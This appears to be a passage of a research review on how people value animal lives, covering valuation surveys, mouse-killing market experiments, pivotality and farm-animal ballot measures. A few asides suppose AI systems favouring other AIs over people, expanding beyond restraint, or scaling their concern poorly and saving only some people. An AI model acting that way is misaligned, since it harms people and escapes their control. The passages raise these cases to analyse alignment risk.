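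Later studies disagree about how often people offer more money to protect more animals. In 1993 a panel of economists under Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government to require a scope test, which checks whether people offer more for a larger benefit. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson 1997) reviewed earlier tests and concluded that most surveys passed. *Adequate Responsiveness to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train 2012) looked at more than a hundred studies and found that only about a third passed every test they reported, while about half had mixed results. It also argued that the test is too easy to pass. If people had offered $80 to save 2,000 birds and $110 to save 200,000, a large enough survey would have passed, even though the extra 198,000 birds added only $30. Richardson and Loomis did find higher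 offers for larger gains in a species' population, so the flat response to the birds is an extreme case. But offers usually seem to grow much more slowly than the number of animals.

Concern that barely grows with the number of lives at stake is easy to satisfy with a token effort. An AI system that would give up almost as much to save ten thousand people as to save eight billion might save only the ten thousand.

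### Animals against people

Some psychologists ask whose life should come first, without bringing in money. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and colleagues (2021) gave 622 adults and children aged five to nine dilemmas in which they could save either people or animals. Many children valued one dog's life as much as one person's, and they often chose several dogs over one person. They valued pigs less, but a majority still saved ten pigs rather than one human. Most adults saved one human over even a hundred dogs or a hundred pigs. Wilks and colleagues concluded that people probably learn from those around them to rank humans far above animals, although the study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people as they grew up.

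The belief that humans have richer minds seems to explain only part of why adults rank humans first. In six studies with 2,217 participants, reported in *Humans First: Why People Value Animals Less Than Humans*, Caviola and colleagues (2022) described some animals as having mental capacities equal to or greater than those of the humans in the same dilemma. Most participants still saved the humans. All else equal, participants gave more weight to individuals with greater mental capacity, but species membership mattered more. Many also thought that every species should put its own members first. Anyone who holds that principle consistently would have trouble objecting to an AI that put other AI systems ahead of people.

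The dilemmas in both studies measure concern for animals against the desire to save human lives, which is one of the strongest desires people have. Most decisions about animals involve a much weaker competing desire, such as the desire for cheaper eggs. Neither study shows that people would refuse to help animals when no human life was at stake. A person who ranks one human above a hundred dogs can still give up a weekend to look for one lost dog.

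### Which animals attract concern

Concern also varies a great deal between animals, and relatedness to humans explains much of the variation. In *Empathy and Compassion Toward Other Species Decrease With Evolutionary Divergence Time*, Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) showed 3,500 people online pairs of photographs of living things. They asked some participants which they understood better emotionally, and others which they would save from death. The longer ago a species' ancestors split from ours, the less often people picked it. Beyond a certain evolutionary distance, people picked species about equally rarely.

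How much people care about an animal also depends on its size and looks. *The Twenty Most Charismatic Species* (Albert, Luque and Courchamp, 2018) combined surveys with the animals shown on zoo websites and the covers of animated films. Tigers, lions and elephants came first, and eighteen of the twenty species were mammals. The exceptions were the great white shark and the crocodile, which suggests that large, frightening animals can be popular too. The amounts in Richardson and Loomis's survey data fit this pattern, with the shiner at the bottom, and US government spending also favours large, familiar animals.

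How people use an animal also affects their concern for it. In *The Effect of Categorization as Food on the Perceived Moral Standing of Animals*, Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) told participants about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea. Participants who read that local people ate its meat thought it less able to suffer, and gave it less moral concern, than participants who read only about its biology. The effect was the same whether local people hunted the kangaroos or collected ones that a storm had killed. The models in the previous section treat a strong want and a weak one as separate quantities that compete for the same resources, but in this study the desire for meat, or just the thought of other people's desire for it, seems to have reduced concern for the animal.

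### How many people want to ban slaughterhouses

In October 2017 the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how people extend moral concern, asked 1,094 US adults whether they agreed with the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses." Of those with an opinion, 47 percent agreed (Anthis 2017, *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*). The institute had predicted between 15 and 42 percent.

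The same respondents held other views that are hard to reconcile with a ban. Of those with an opinion, 97.5 percent agreed that eating animals or being vegetarian "is a personal choice." Only 32.5 percent supported a ban on animal farming, although farmers could sell very little meat without slaughterhouses. And 75 percent said the animal products they bought usually came from humanely treated animals, though by Faunalytics' figure 99 percent of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms.

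Norwood and Murray (2018), two researchers at Oklahoma State University, thought the result "frankly seemed outrageous" and repeated the questions almost exactly in *Food Demand Survey*. They also found 47 percent support. They then asked the supporters whether they had known that, without slaughterhouses, they could not eat meat. About 27 percent said no, and counting them as opponents lowered support to 34 percent. Only about 5.5 percent of the sample called themselves vegetarian or vegan. Norwood and Murray considered even 34 percent too high, because earlier questions, including one about discomfort with the food industry, may have made people more sympathetic.

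A question's wording can also make people notice the implication before they answer. In Britton and Norwood's *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?* (2022), about half of the respondents saw the original statement, and the other half saw a version that added "and will stop eating meat." In an unofficial tally of part of the data, 26 percent agreed with the original and 18 percent with the longer version. Many people chose "no opinion", especially on the original. Among those who took a side, about 42 percent supported the original, close to the earlier surveys, and 24 percent supported the longer version.

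Support for the ban dropped most when researchers presented it as a proposal before Congress. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* reports two surveys from 2022 in which respondents read a definition of slaughterhouses, an argument that killing animals is wrong, and a counterargument about personal choice, affordable meat and humane practices. In the first survey, of 700 people, 20.4 percent supported the ban. When the researchers also asked people to explain their answer, support was 7.9 percent, but the margins of error overlap, so the effect of having to explain is uncertain. In the second survey, of 2,698 people, all of whom had to explain their answer, 15.7 percent supported the ban and 67.7 percent opposed it. Excluding the undecided, support was about 19 percent.

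Rethink Priorities argues that repeating the original survey cannot reveal a fault in its question. That seems right, and it matters because the Sentience Institute has run the survey in six different years up to 2025 (Anthis and Ladak, 2026, *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025*). But the newer question isn't neutral. Its argument for the ban is that killing animals is always wrong, which few meat-eaters believe, and its argument against is that current practices are humane. An argument about suffering might have won more support for the ban.

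The people behind the higher figures may have understood the question and answered sincerely. Norwood and Murray concluded that most Americans eat meat but also dislike the idea of slaughterhouses. Such a person can agree with a short statement against slaughterhouses, then oppose the ban once she is reminded that she wants to eat meat. Her dislike of slaughterhouses is real but weaker than her wish to eat meat, and the original question addressed only the dislike.

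### What an answer costs

Even survey questions about money usually involve no actual payment. Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, used 28 studies to compare what people said they would pay with what they paid when the money was real. In the median comparison, the hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one. The average ratio was higher, about 2.6, because a few of the gaps were very large. People's stated offers for eagles and hens are therefore probably too high but still reflect real concern.

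A yes-or-no poll doesn't produce a dollar amount that researchers could correct. Someone who calls battery cages unacceptable does not have to pay for other eggs, and Andrea Polanco, the Faunalytics study's lead author, told Sentient that many people who oppose these practices struggle to change their behaviour. People may also exaggerate when they expect a survey to influence policy. A respondent who wants netting over the ponds can name a high figure in the hope that everyone will have to pay for the netting.

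Norwood and Murray suggest that surveys can sometimes reveal more about the laws and institutions people want than about how they will behave individually. If so, polls would predict referendum results better than supermarket purchases. To find out whether a respondent would still protect an animal if the decision were hers alone, researchers have to give her a choice that involves a real animal and real money.

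## Experiments in which people decide whether mice live, alone and in groups

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) gave people a choice between money and the life of a mouse. Some chose alone, and others chose while bargaining with one another. Those who bargained were much more willing to let the mouse die, and Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Later experiments cast doubt on that conclusion but also give a clearer idea of when a group will kill animals that most of its members would have spared.

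### Ten euros or a mouse

The experiment took place in Bonn in May 2012. The instructions, which Bart Wilson quotes in an article for Econlib, told each participant that "the life of a mouse is entrusted to your care" and that the mouse was young and healthy and would probably live about two years. She picked one of two trivia quizzes. If she picked the first, she earned nothing beyond the 20 euros everyone got for coming, and the mouse lived. If she picked the second, she earned another 10 euros, and the experimenters had the mouse gassed. A 30-second film showed her how mice die this way.

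Of the 124 people who decided alone, 57 took the money, or 45.9 percent. Falk and Szech offered other participants a list of rising sums, and 27.1 percent turned down even the largest, 50 euros, according to a passage of their paper quoted on the web page *Markets Tempt*. At 10 euros, the list gave about the same result as the single offer. Nearly half of the participants would therefore accept 10 euros or less for a mouse's life, about a quarter required between 10 and 50 euros, and the rest would have wanted more than 50 or refused any sum. Falk and Szech speculated that the people who refused every offer were following a rule against exchanging a life for money, but some may have been willing to accept a higher sum, such as 60 euros.

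Laboratories had bred the mice for research, found them unsuitable, and would normally have gassed them. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) used surplus mice of the same kind in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, and explain that the experiment saved many animals that would otherwise all have died. Participants learned this only afterwards, so when they chose, they had reason to think the mouse would live unless they took the money. People who know that an animal will die unless somebody pays may feel less responsible for its death. A shopper looking at a chicken already in the freezer is closer to that position, and the mouse experiments do not show what she would do.

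The participants were mostly university students, and 10 euros is a small sum even to a student, so their choices are weak evidence of what people would do for a year's wages. Some may also have seen mice as pests, and nobody asked them beforehand whether they thought killing a mouse was wrong. Still, the choice seems to reflect a person's character. Falk and colleagues cite research in which people who let the mouse die scored as less agreeable and more Machiavellian on personality tests, though keeping a pet made no difference.

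### The same choice with a trading partner

In the two-person market, a buyer and a seller could split 20 euros if they agreed on a price for the seller's mouse, which would then be killed. If either refused to trade, the mouse lived. They had three minutes to exchange offers by computer. In an example from Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*, they agree on 8 euros, so the seller gets 8 and the buyer gets 12. The experimenters ran ten rounds and picked one at random to count. Of the 36 sellers, 26 (72.2 percent) were willing to accept 10 euros or less.

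The larger market had nine sellers, each with a mouse, and seven buyers. Of the sellers, 75.9 percent were willing to accept 10 euros or less, and prices fell over successive rounds. Falk and Szech found only small differences between individual and market choices when the goods had no moral importance. Szech explains in the University of Bonn's announcement, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), that people trading such goods have no guilt to share and nothing to excuse.

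In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, the German economists Friedrich Breyer and Joachim Weimann (2014) argue that Falk and Szech reversed the labels on their market and non-market conditions. In most markets, a consumer sees a fixed price and decides whether to pay it, as when choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate. Breyer and Weimann argue that the people who decided alone were in the same position, since they could buy a mouse's life for 10 euros. They consider haggling over a known sum the unusual procedure, so they read the results as showing that people behave better in markets. The dispute is largely about the word "market". Both kinds of exchange exist, and Breyer and Weimann's description of the lone choice fits the way people buy eggs.

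Breyer and Weimann's second objection, about how many mice died, is more important. In the two-person market 47.7 percent of the mice died, hardly different from the 45.9 percent among people deciding alone. Falk and Szech replied that the market figure should have been much lower, because a trade needed two willing people. If 45.9 percent of people will let a mouse die for 10 euros, the chance that two people picked at random both will is 0.459 × 0.459, or about 21 percent. But Breyer and Weimann point out that the two traders did not have to split the 20 euros equally. Someone who would let the mouse die for 4 euros could offer up to 16 to a more reluctant partner. The expected figure is therefore above 21 percent, but how far above depends on how people's prices are distributed.

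*Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) cites work by Sutter and colleagues showing that prices in such a market can also fall without any change in the traders' morals. With nine sellers and only seven buyers, at least two sellers go without a trade in each round. A seller who has been asking for 10 euros may notice this and ask for 7, although she would have accepted 7 from the start. The price then reflects the competition between sellers and the preferences of the least reluctant among them, and the average seller may still care about her mouse as much as before.

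### Does trading make people care less, or does repetition?

The people who decided alone chose once, while the traders played ten rounds. Falk and Szech classified each trader by the lowest price she would accept in any of the ten. This makes a big difference if people are inconsistent. A person with a 10 percent chance of accepting 10 euros in each round has a 65 percent chance of accepting it at least once in ten rounds.

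Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, ran an experiment with 604 students in Zurich to separate trading from repetition. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for surgery for a leprosy patient in India. In the market version, two people bargained over 20 francs, and if they agreed on a split, the patient got nothing. In the other version, one person decided alone which splits between herself and a silent partner she would accept. Some participants did this once and others ten times. This is the share who would accept 10 francs or less at the patient's expense:

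| | One round | Ten rounds (each person's lowest price) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The gap between trading and deciding alone nearly disappears when the number of rounds is the same, and the difference that remains at ten rounds could easily be chance. Comparing lone choosers who decided once with traders who played ten rounds, as Falk and Szech did, gives almost the same gap as with the mice. Bartling and colleagues also asked another 62 participants how most people would judge someone who took 20 francs instead of letting the donation go ahead, and 61 expected disapproval. The result therefore wasn't due to the students seeing nothing wrong with taking the money.

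Bartling and colleagues conclude that repeated play, not trading, eroded moral values. "Eroded" may be too strong, because people did not become steadily more selfish; the average share willing to take 10 francs or less was stable from round to round. When they used each person's median price instead of the lowest, the ten-round figures fell to about 57 percent, whether people traded or decided alone, so part of the apparent effect of repetition came from counting each person's most selfish round. The rest of the effect is real but unexplained. About 60 percent of the people who decided alone ten times changed their price at least once, and they may have treated a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another.

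Ziegler and colleagues also kept the number of rounds equal, but they found that trading made people more selfish. Their traders could earn money by cancelling donations for measles vaccines. The two results may differ because the people who decided alone faced different choices. In Zurich, a person who decided alone and took the money usually earned something for a partner too, which may have made the choice feel less selfish. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, a person who decided alone earned money only for themselves. If trading makes a harmful deal easier to accept because the other trader also benefits, the Zurich design would hide that effect by giving everyone a partner.

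Ziegler and colleagues found the largest effect when they changed how much one person could trade. In one market, each of five buyers and five sellers could trade a single unit, so a trader who refused to trade could reduce the number of cancelled vaccine donations. Only 16 percent tried to make trades that cancelled a donation for a tiny gain. In another market, any trader could supply or buy everything, so someone else could always make a trade that one person refused. In that market, 83 percent tried to make such trades, and the overall result was the same as if nobody had cared about the vaccines.

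Yet the traders in both markets considered the trades about equally wrong. The result was also the same when Ziegler and colleagues grouped people whose earlier choices had all been close to the median, so a few callous people were not responsible either. Traders in these markets came away thinking that the others cared less than they actually did, and an observer who saw only the trades would have made the same mistake.

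### Eight people and eight mice

Luetge and Rusch (2013) asked in a letter, *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, which alternative to markets would do less moral damage. In a reply published with the letter, Falk and Szech said that trading shows people what others are willing to do, lets them share the guilt, and makes each person less likely to be pivotal, that is, to change the outcome by her own choice. They thought that guilt-sharing and low pivotality could also affect groups outside markets.

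Falk and colleagues tested pivotality with 252 people, mainly undergraduates, in Bonn. Of these, 124 decided alone about one mouse each. They were apparently the same 124 people Falk and Szech reported on in 2013, since the number and the result both match, so their 46 percent does not independently confirm the earlier finding.

The other 128 were in sixteen groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Everyone chose at the same time, without talking. Members who chose the money got 10 euros each whatever the others did, and those who chose to spare the mice got nothing extra. If any member chose the money, all eight mice died. The experimenters did not tell members what the others had chosen, and they paid everyone in sealed envelopes.

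In the groups, 58.6 percent of people chose the money, compared with 46.0 percent of those who decided alone. If the procedure had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100, so the evidence for an effect is moderate. Every group had at least one member who chose the money, and all 128 mice died.

A member who cares only about the results has to compare a certain 10 euros with an uncertain rescue. If *p* is the chance that all seven others spare the mice, and *v* is what the eight mice are worth to her in euros, she should spare them only if

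*p* × *v* > 10

When she decides alone, *p* is 1, and she spares the mice if they are worth more than 10 euros to her. If she thinks there is a 35 percent chance that all the others will spare them, the mice have to be worth about 29 euros to her, and at 3.5 percent, about 286 euros.

Falk and colleagues asked members, right after they chose, how likely their own choice was to matter. A quarter of them said 3.5 percent or less, and another quarter said more than 35 percent. Members who gave higher estimates chose the money much less often. The estimates were generally too high. Since 41.4 percent of people spared the mice, the chance that all seven other members did so was about 0.2 percent.

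Beliefs may explain the choices less well than this suggests. Someone who would spare the mice may expect others to do the same, and someone who wants the money may prefer to think that another member will take it anyway. Beliefs would then partly result from how much people care about the mice, as well as influencing their choices. The comparison between groups and lone choosers avoids this problem because it does not depend on these beliefs.

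Falk and colleagues also used members' beliefs about what the others would do to estimate that the eight mice were worth about 71 euros to the average member, and that only 8.9 percent would have let all eight die for 10 euros if deciding alone. This assumes that beliefs were unrelated to concern. The 8.9 percent is probably too low, because it relies heavily on members who expected the others to spare the mice, and they may have been unusually caring themselves. It is also hard to reconcile with the 46 percent who let one mouse die, unless people value eight mice far more than one. They may not, since people surveyed about waterfowl by Desvousges and colleagues offered hardly more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000. But even if the eight mice were worth only 20 euros to the average member, the groups did badly by their own standards, because members earned an average of 5.86 euros each from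 choices that killed all the mice.

Some members followed a rule instead of calculating the effect of their choice. Among those who were certain that their choice would make no difference, 17.9 percent still refused the money, but they were too few to save any mice.

### The same procedure with a children's charity

Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with donations to a charity for children with cancer. A person deciding alone could keep 10 euros or have 15 euros donated to the charity. For groups of eight, the charity received 120 euros only if nobody in the group kept the money. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept the money, compared with 58.3 percent of those in groups, and no group made a donation.

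The experimenters then told each group whether its donation had survived the first round, and surprised participants with a second. The share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups, but by less than one point among people deciding alone. Group members seem to have learned that they could not rely on one another, since those who lowered their estimate of *p* were more likely to switch to keeping the money.

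In another version, the eight members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once someone had destroyed the donation by keeping the money, about 95 percent of those who chose later in the first round kept the money too. First movers had more reason to hold back, and 43 percent of them kept the money in the first round, about the same as people deciding alone. In the second round, 77 percent of first movers kept it. Only two of the thirty groups made a donation in either round.

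### How much was the rule and how much was the motive

All 128 mice died, but a simple calculation shows that they would almost certainly have died even if the groups had changed nobody's behaviour. Their deaths therefore don't show that people become much more callous in groups.

Of the people who decided alone, 54.1 percent spared the mouse. If eight such people make the same choices in a group, the chance that all eight spare the mice is

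0.541⁸ ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7 percent. The chance that all sixteen groups lose their mice is then 89 percent. For a group's mice to have an even chance, about 92 percent of people would have to be willing to spare them.

People did choose the money more often in the groups, but under this rule that made almost no difference to the mice. It would have mattered much more under a rule that needed a majority. The table gives the chance that a group's mice die, first if 45.9 percent of members choose to kill, as people did alone, and then if 58.6 percent do, as they did in the groups:

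| Who must choose to kill | At 45.9% | At 58.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| At least five of eight | 28% | 56% |
| All eight | 0.2% | 1.4% |

In practice, people would not choose the same way under all three rules, because the rule affects how much each choice matters. Even so, depending on the rule, the mice can be almost certain to die or almost certain to live without any change in people's concern for them. A forecaster who knew that 54 percent of people would spare a mouse would still need to know how many people must choose to kill it for it to die.

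By the same arithmetic, if people could survive only if eight AI systems all held back from expanding, and each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, people would have a 43 percent chance of surviving.

### When a vote hardly counts

Elections seem to have the opposite effect. *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2009) argues that an option voters consider morally better is more likely to win a large election than a small one, even with the same mix of preferences. In its laboratory elections, voters chose the ethical option more often when their vote was less likely to decide the outcome, whereas people in the mouse groups chose it less often when they thought their choice was unlikely to matter.

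The two results are compatible because the selfish choice earns money under different conditions. A member of a mouse group gets 10 euros for choosing the money, even if her choice has no effect on the mice. A voter who votes for her own financial interest gets the money only if her side wins. If her vote is unlikely to decide the outcome, she gives up little by voting the other way, as the theory of expressive voting holds.

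Suppose Anna values the lives of eight mice at 40 euros, Ben values them at 6 euros, and each gets satisfaction worth 50 cents from choosing to spare them, whatever happens to the mice. If each decided alone, Anna would spare the mice and Ben would take 10 euros. Now suppose each has a 10 percent chance of making the choice that decides the outcome.

In a mouse group, sparing the mice is worth 4.50 euros to Anna, which is 10 percent of 40 euros, plus 50 cents. She can have 10 euros for certain, so she takes the money, and so does Ben. In an election where everyone gets 10 euros if the side that wants to kill the mice wins, a vote for that side is worth 10 percent of 10 euros, or 1 euro. A vote for the mice is worth 4.50 euros to Anna and 1.10 euros to Ben, so both vote to spare them. The low chance of deciding the outcome makes Anna act worse in the group than she would alone, but makes Ben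 act better in the election.

Separate purchases are like the mouse groups in this respect, and a vote to ban cages is like the election, so the difference could help produce the vote-buy gap. Anna's vote for the mice reflects what she would do if the decision were hers alone, but Ben's does not, because he would switch to the money once his chance of deciding the election rose above one in eight.

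The wider evidence on pivotality is mixed. Ziegler and colleagues cite a voting experiment by Brütt, Schram and Sonnemans that found no clear effect of making votes less likely to count. They also cite Bartling and Özdemir, who found that when a social norm clearly condemned the selfish choice, participants did not use the excuse that somebody else would do the harm anyway. But the traders in Ziegler and colleagues' own experiment used that excuse freely while agreeing that the trades were wrong, so a shared norm does not always prevent it.

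## Farm animals: what people vote for, what they buy and what laws do

Outside the laboratory, people make decisions about farm animals whenever they shop, and occasionally they vote on the same question. Their votes differ so much from their purchases that a forecast of the votes based only on purchases would be badly wrong.

### How many animals people farm and kill

People killed about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). Most were chickens. Animal advocates seldom mention ducks, but the 4.2 billion killed outnumbered the pigs, sheep and cows combined.

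The FAO reports fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate the number of animals from that. Sentient Media's *How many animals are killed for food every day?* describes how Alison Mood and Phil Brooke did this for wild fish and arrived at between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion a year. For farmed fish, Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) gives a central estimate of 111 billion, but the true number could be from 39 to 216 billion.

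The Sentience Institute estimates that 99 percent of livestock in the United States lived on factory farms in 2022. Its researchers applied the government's definition of a concentrated feeding operation to the agricultural census, which records how many animals each farm keeps. The definition depends on the number of animals and on whether they are confined for at least 45 days a year, but ignores how much space each animal has. A steer that grazes for a year and then goes to a feedlot counts as factory-farmed.

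Worldwide, an estimated 74 percent of farmed land animals live on factory farms, or about 23 billion at any one time. This estimate is much less reliable because it depends on assumptions from the Worldwatch Institute, which does not clearly document its method. Among animals killed each year, the share from factory farms may be higher. Chickens are the animals most likely to live on factory farms, and because most farmed chickens die within two months, they make up a larger share of a year's deaths than of the animals alive on a given day.

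### Votes for hens and purchases of caged eggs

In 2008 Californians voted on Proposition 2, which required farms in the state to give hens, pregnant pigs and veal calves enough room to turn around and stretch their limbs. In *Why don't people vote like they shop?*, the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk points out that 63 percent voted yes at a time when 90 to 95 percent of the eggs Californians bought came from small cages.

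Proposition 12 followed in 2018. According to a campaign page, *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill* (2026), it banned the sale of products from hens, breeding pigs and veal calves kept without enough room to lie down, stand up, turn around and extend their limbs. The ban also covers animals raised in other states. More than 7.5 million people voted for it, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded* (2026). Massachusetts voters had passed a similar sales ban, Question 3, in 2016.

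| Measure | Voted yes | Cage-free share before the law applied |
|---|---|---|
| California Proposition 2 (2008) | 63% | 5–10% of eggs bought in the state |
| Massachusetts Question 3 (2016) | 78% | about 10% of hens nationwide |
| California Proposition 12 (2018) | 63% | 14% of eggs eaten in the state |

The 14 percent comes from supermarket scanner data in the NC State Economist (2022).

These figures would not show a gap between voting and buying if the people who voted yes were not the people who bought eggs from caged hens. That is somewhat plausible, because many residents don't vote. The 7.5 million people who voted for Proposition 12 were only about 19 percent of California's 40 million residents, not far above the 14 percent of eggs that were cage-free. But about 8.2 million people, or 22 percent of residents at the time, voted for Proposition 2, when cage-free eggs were at most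 a tenth of purchases. Even if yes-voters bought all the cage-free eggs, and ate as many eggs as other people, more than half of the eggs they ate must have come from caged hens.

Egg producers sometimes suggest that the people who vote are more sympathetic to animals than the people who shop. Modern Farmer's *Voting One Way, Eating Another* (2013) disputes this, citing experiments in which Lusk and Norwood taught people about farming and then had them spend real money on meat and eggs. Yes-voters can't simply be avoiding eggs, either, because WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage-free eggs?* reports an industry figure that 94 percent of American households buy them.

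The clearest evidence comes from giving the same people both choices. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) used real food and real money. Participants chose a snack, then voted on whether to ban the snacks made with eggs from caged hens. Some people who had just chosen such a snack voted to ban it. The experiment was the first to reproduce the vote-buy gap in a laboratory, and it shows that differences between who votes and who buys cannot fully explain the gap.

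Paul and colleagues also varied the procedure to find out why people voted differently from how they shopped. A thesis on the experiment, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, reported no strong support for any of the explanations it tested. The published paper found some support for two explanations. Some shoppers may wrongly believe that they already buy cage-free eggs, and some voters may side with whatever they expect the majority to choose.

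Ignorance probably explains part of the gap. Choices' *Do consumers really know what cage-free is and what it entails?* suggests that shoppers may misunderstand the terms for different housing systems. European egg cartons carry a code for the housing system, but G4Food's *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini* explains that the label on a jar of mayonnaise or a packet of biscuits does not show how the hens lived. Shoppers who object to caged eggs can do little to avoid them in such products, but a law can cover them all. However, many shoppers read the carton correctly and still buy the cheaper eggs.

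### The price of one hen and the price of all of them

Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite an estimate that cage-free white eggs cost $1 more per dozen than ordinary ones, a premium of 56 percent. The average Californian eats about 300 eggs a year, roughly what one hen lays. A shopper who switched would therefore pay about $25 more a year to get one hen out of a cage.

A law spreads the cost across everyone who buys eggs. Proposition 2 as first written covered only farms in California, but the legislature extended it to all eggs sold in the state, and both rules took effect in 2015. In *The Impact of Farm Animal Housing Restrictions on Egg Prices, Consumer Welfare, and Production in California*, the economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk (2018) estimated that the rules raised egg prices by an average of 22 percent through September 2016. The increase fell from about 33 percent at first to about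 9 percent in the last six months of that period. For eggs that would have sold at $2 a dozen, a 22 percent rise adds $11 to one person's yearly bill, and a 9 percent rise adds $4.50.

In return, some 40 million hens that laid eggs for Californians had more room. Each hen gained less than the shopper could buy for one, because the 2015 rules still allowed cages if they were roomier. Even so, a person could reasonably refuse to pay $25 for one hen and agree to pay $11 for all of them. The law costs each person less, so it can pass even among voters whose willingness to pay doesn't depend on how many hens it helps.

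Much of the gap between votes and purchases therefore comes from people's unwillingness to pay more unless others do too. In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Lusk recalls fellow economist Glynn Tonsor calling Proposition 2 an unfunded mandate, because voters demanded methods that shoppers would not pay for. This was a fair description of the measure on the ballot, which left California's farms to compete with eggs from caged hens in other states. But once the rules covered every egg on the shelf, prices rose and shoppers did pay. Farmers still lost business. Mullally and Lusk estimated that California's egg production fell by about 35 percent.

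Proposition 12 had a similar effect on pork. *Proposition 12 Pork Retail Price Impacts on California Consumers* (Hawkins, Arita and Meyer, 2024) found that the products it covered became about 20 percent more expensive in the months after enforcement began in 2023. The price of bacon rose by 16 percent and that of pork loin by 41 percent. The effect of going fully cage-free in 2022 on egg prices is harder to isolate, because bird flu killed tens of millions of American hens over the same period and raised egg prices everywhere.

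States have also loosened protections for hens when eggs became expensive or seemed likely to run short, though they kept most of the protection on paper. In February 2025, with eggs at record prices, Nevada's legislature allowed the state to suspend its cage-free rule for 120 days. Massachusetts had weakened its own rule in December 2021, shortly before it took effect, because legislators feared it would leave shops short of eggs. They cut the required floor space for each hen in multi-level barns from 1.5 square feet to 1.

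### Where voters say no

Switzerland, which had effectively banned battery cages three decades earlier, voted in September 2022 on an initiative against factory farming. The proposal went much further than the American ones. It would have raised the minimum standards for keeping all farm animals to those set in 2018 by Bio Suisse, the main Swiss organic label, and applied them to imports too. Farmers would have had up to 25 years to adapt. About 63 percent voted no, after opponents warned that animal products would cost 20 to 40 percent more.

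Yet the 37 percent who voted yes were a much larger group than organic purchases would suggest, since organic food made up only about 11 percent of Swiss food sales. So a gap between how people vote and what they buy can exist even when the vote fails.

American voters rejected two local measures in November 2024. Measure J would have phased out large animal farms in Sonoma County, California, within three years. It threatened roughly two dozen farms, many of them family dairies and poultry farms, and about 85 percent of voters opposed it. Denver's Ordinance 309 would have banned slaughterhouses in the city. It affected one business, an employee-owned lamb plant with about 160 workers. The ordinance won 36 percent of the vote, well below the 47 percent who supported slaughterhouse bans in the polls.

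Higher food prices can't easily explain these two defeats. Denver residents could still have bought lamb from elsewhere, and Sonoma's shops would have kept selling milk and eggs from other counties. Each measure would have cost the average voter almost nothing, much less than Proposition 12 cost the average Californian. But both would have taken away the livelihoods of people living nearby. Apart from higher prices, the cost of Proposition 12's pork rules fell largely on farmers in states such as Iowa, who couldn't vote in California.

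This result fits poorly with the theory of expressive voting, because voters in Sonoma gave up as little by siding with the animals as voters in other large elections, and most still did not side with them. The result can still fit the theory, since voters can also get satisfaction from supporting local farmers. But the theory then predicts that voters will side with whichever group they feel more for, rather than that the animals will win.

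Campaign money may also have mattered. Opponents greatly outspent supporters in Denver and Sonoma, whereas supporters greatly outspent opponents on Proposition 12. But both sides spent heavily on Proposition 2, which also threatened farmers inside the state and still won 63 percent of the vote. It gave those farmers more than six years to change how they housed their animals, and it didn't require anyone to close.

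### Proposition 12 in the courts and in Congress

The National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation sued to stop Proposition 12. California buys nearly all its pork from other states. The two groups argued that the state was in effect regulating farms in Iowa and North Carolina, and that the burden on the national pork market outweighed any benefit to Californians.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the industry in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* in May 2023. All nine justices rejected the argument that a state law is automatically invalid if it affects business in other states. They split over whether courts should weigh a law's burden on that business against its benefits. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two colleagues thought judges had no way to compare pork producers' lost money with California voters' moral satisfaction. The other two justices in the majority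 thought courts could make the comparison, but that the industry had not shown a large enough burden. The four dissenters would have sent the case back for a lower court to weigh the burden against the benefits.

If one more justice had favoured it, a judge would have weighed a widespread moral preference against an industry's documented losses, and the pigs' protection would have depended on the result. The ruling left that comparison to voters and legislators. Later lawsuits have made other legal arguments. The Supreme Court declined in June 2025 to hear a challenge by Iowa's pork producers, and in July 2025 the Justice Department sued California, arguing that the federal law on egg inspection overrides the state's standards for eggs.

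Congress could remove the protection more directly. Representative Ashley Hinson of Iowa introduced the Save Our Bacon Act in 2025 to stop states from applying such rules to livestock raised elsewhere. Supporters then put nearly the same text into the farm bill, which sets American agricultural policy. The House passed that bill on 30 April 2026. The Senate Agriculture Committee approved a version without the text on 16 September, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'* (2026). The vote was 12 to 11. In a statement carried by KIOW's *Ernst Welcomes Farm Bill Progress, More Work Needed* (2026), Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa said she still wants the final bill to include a "long-term solution to Proposition 12".

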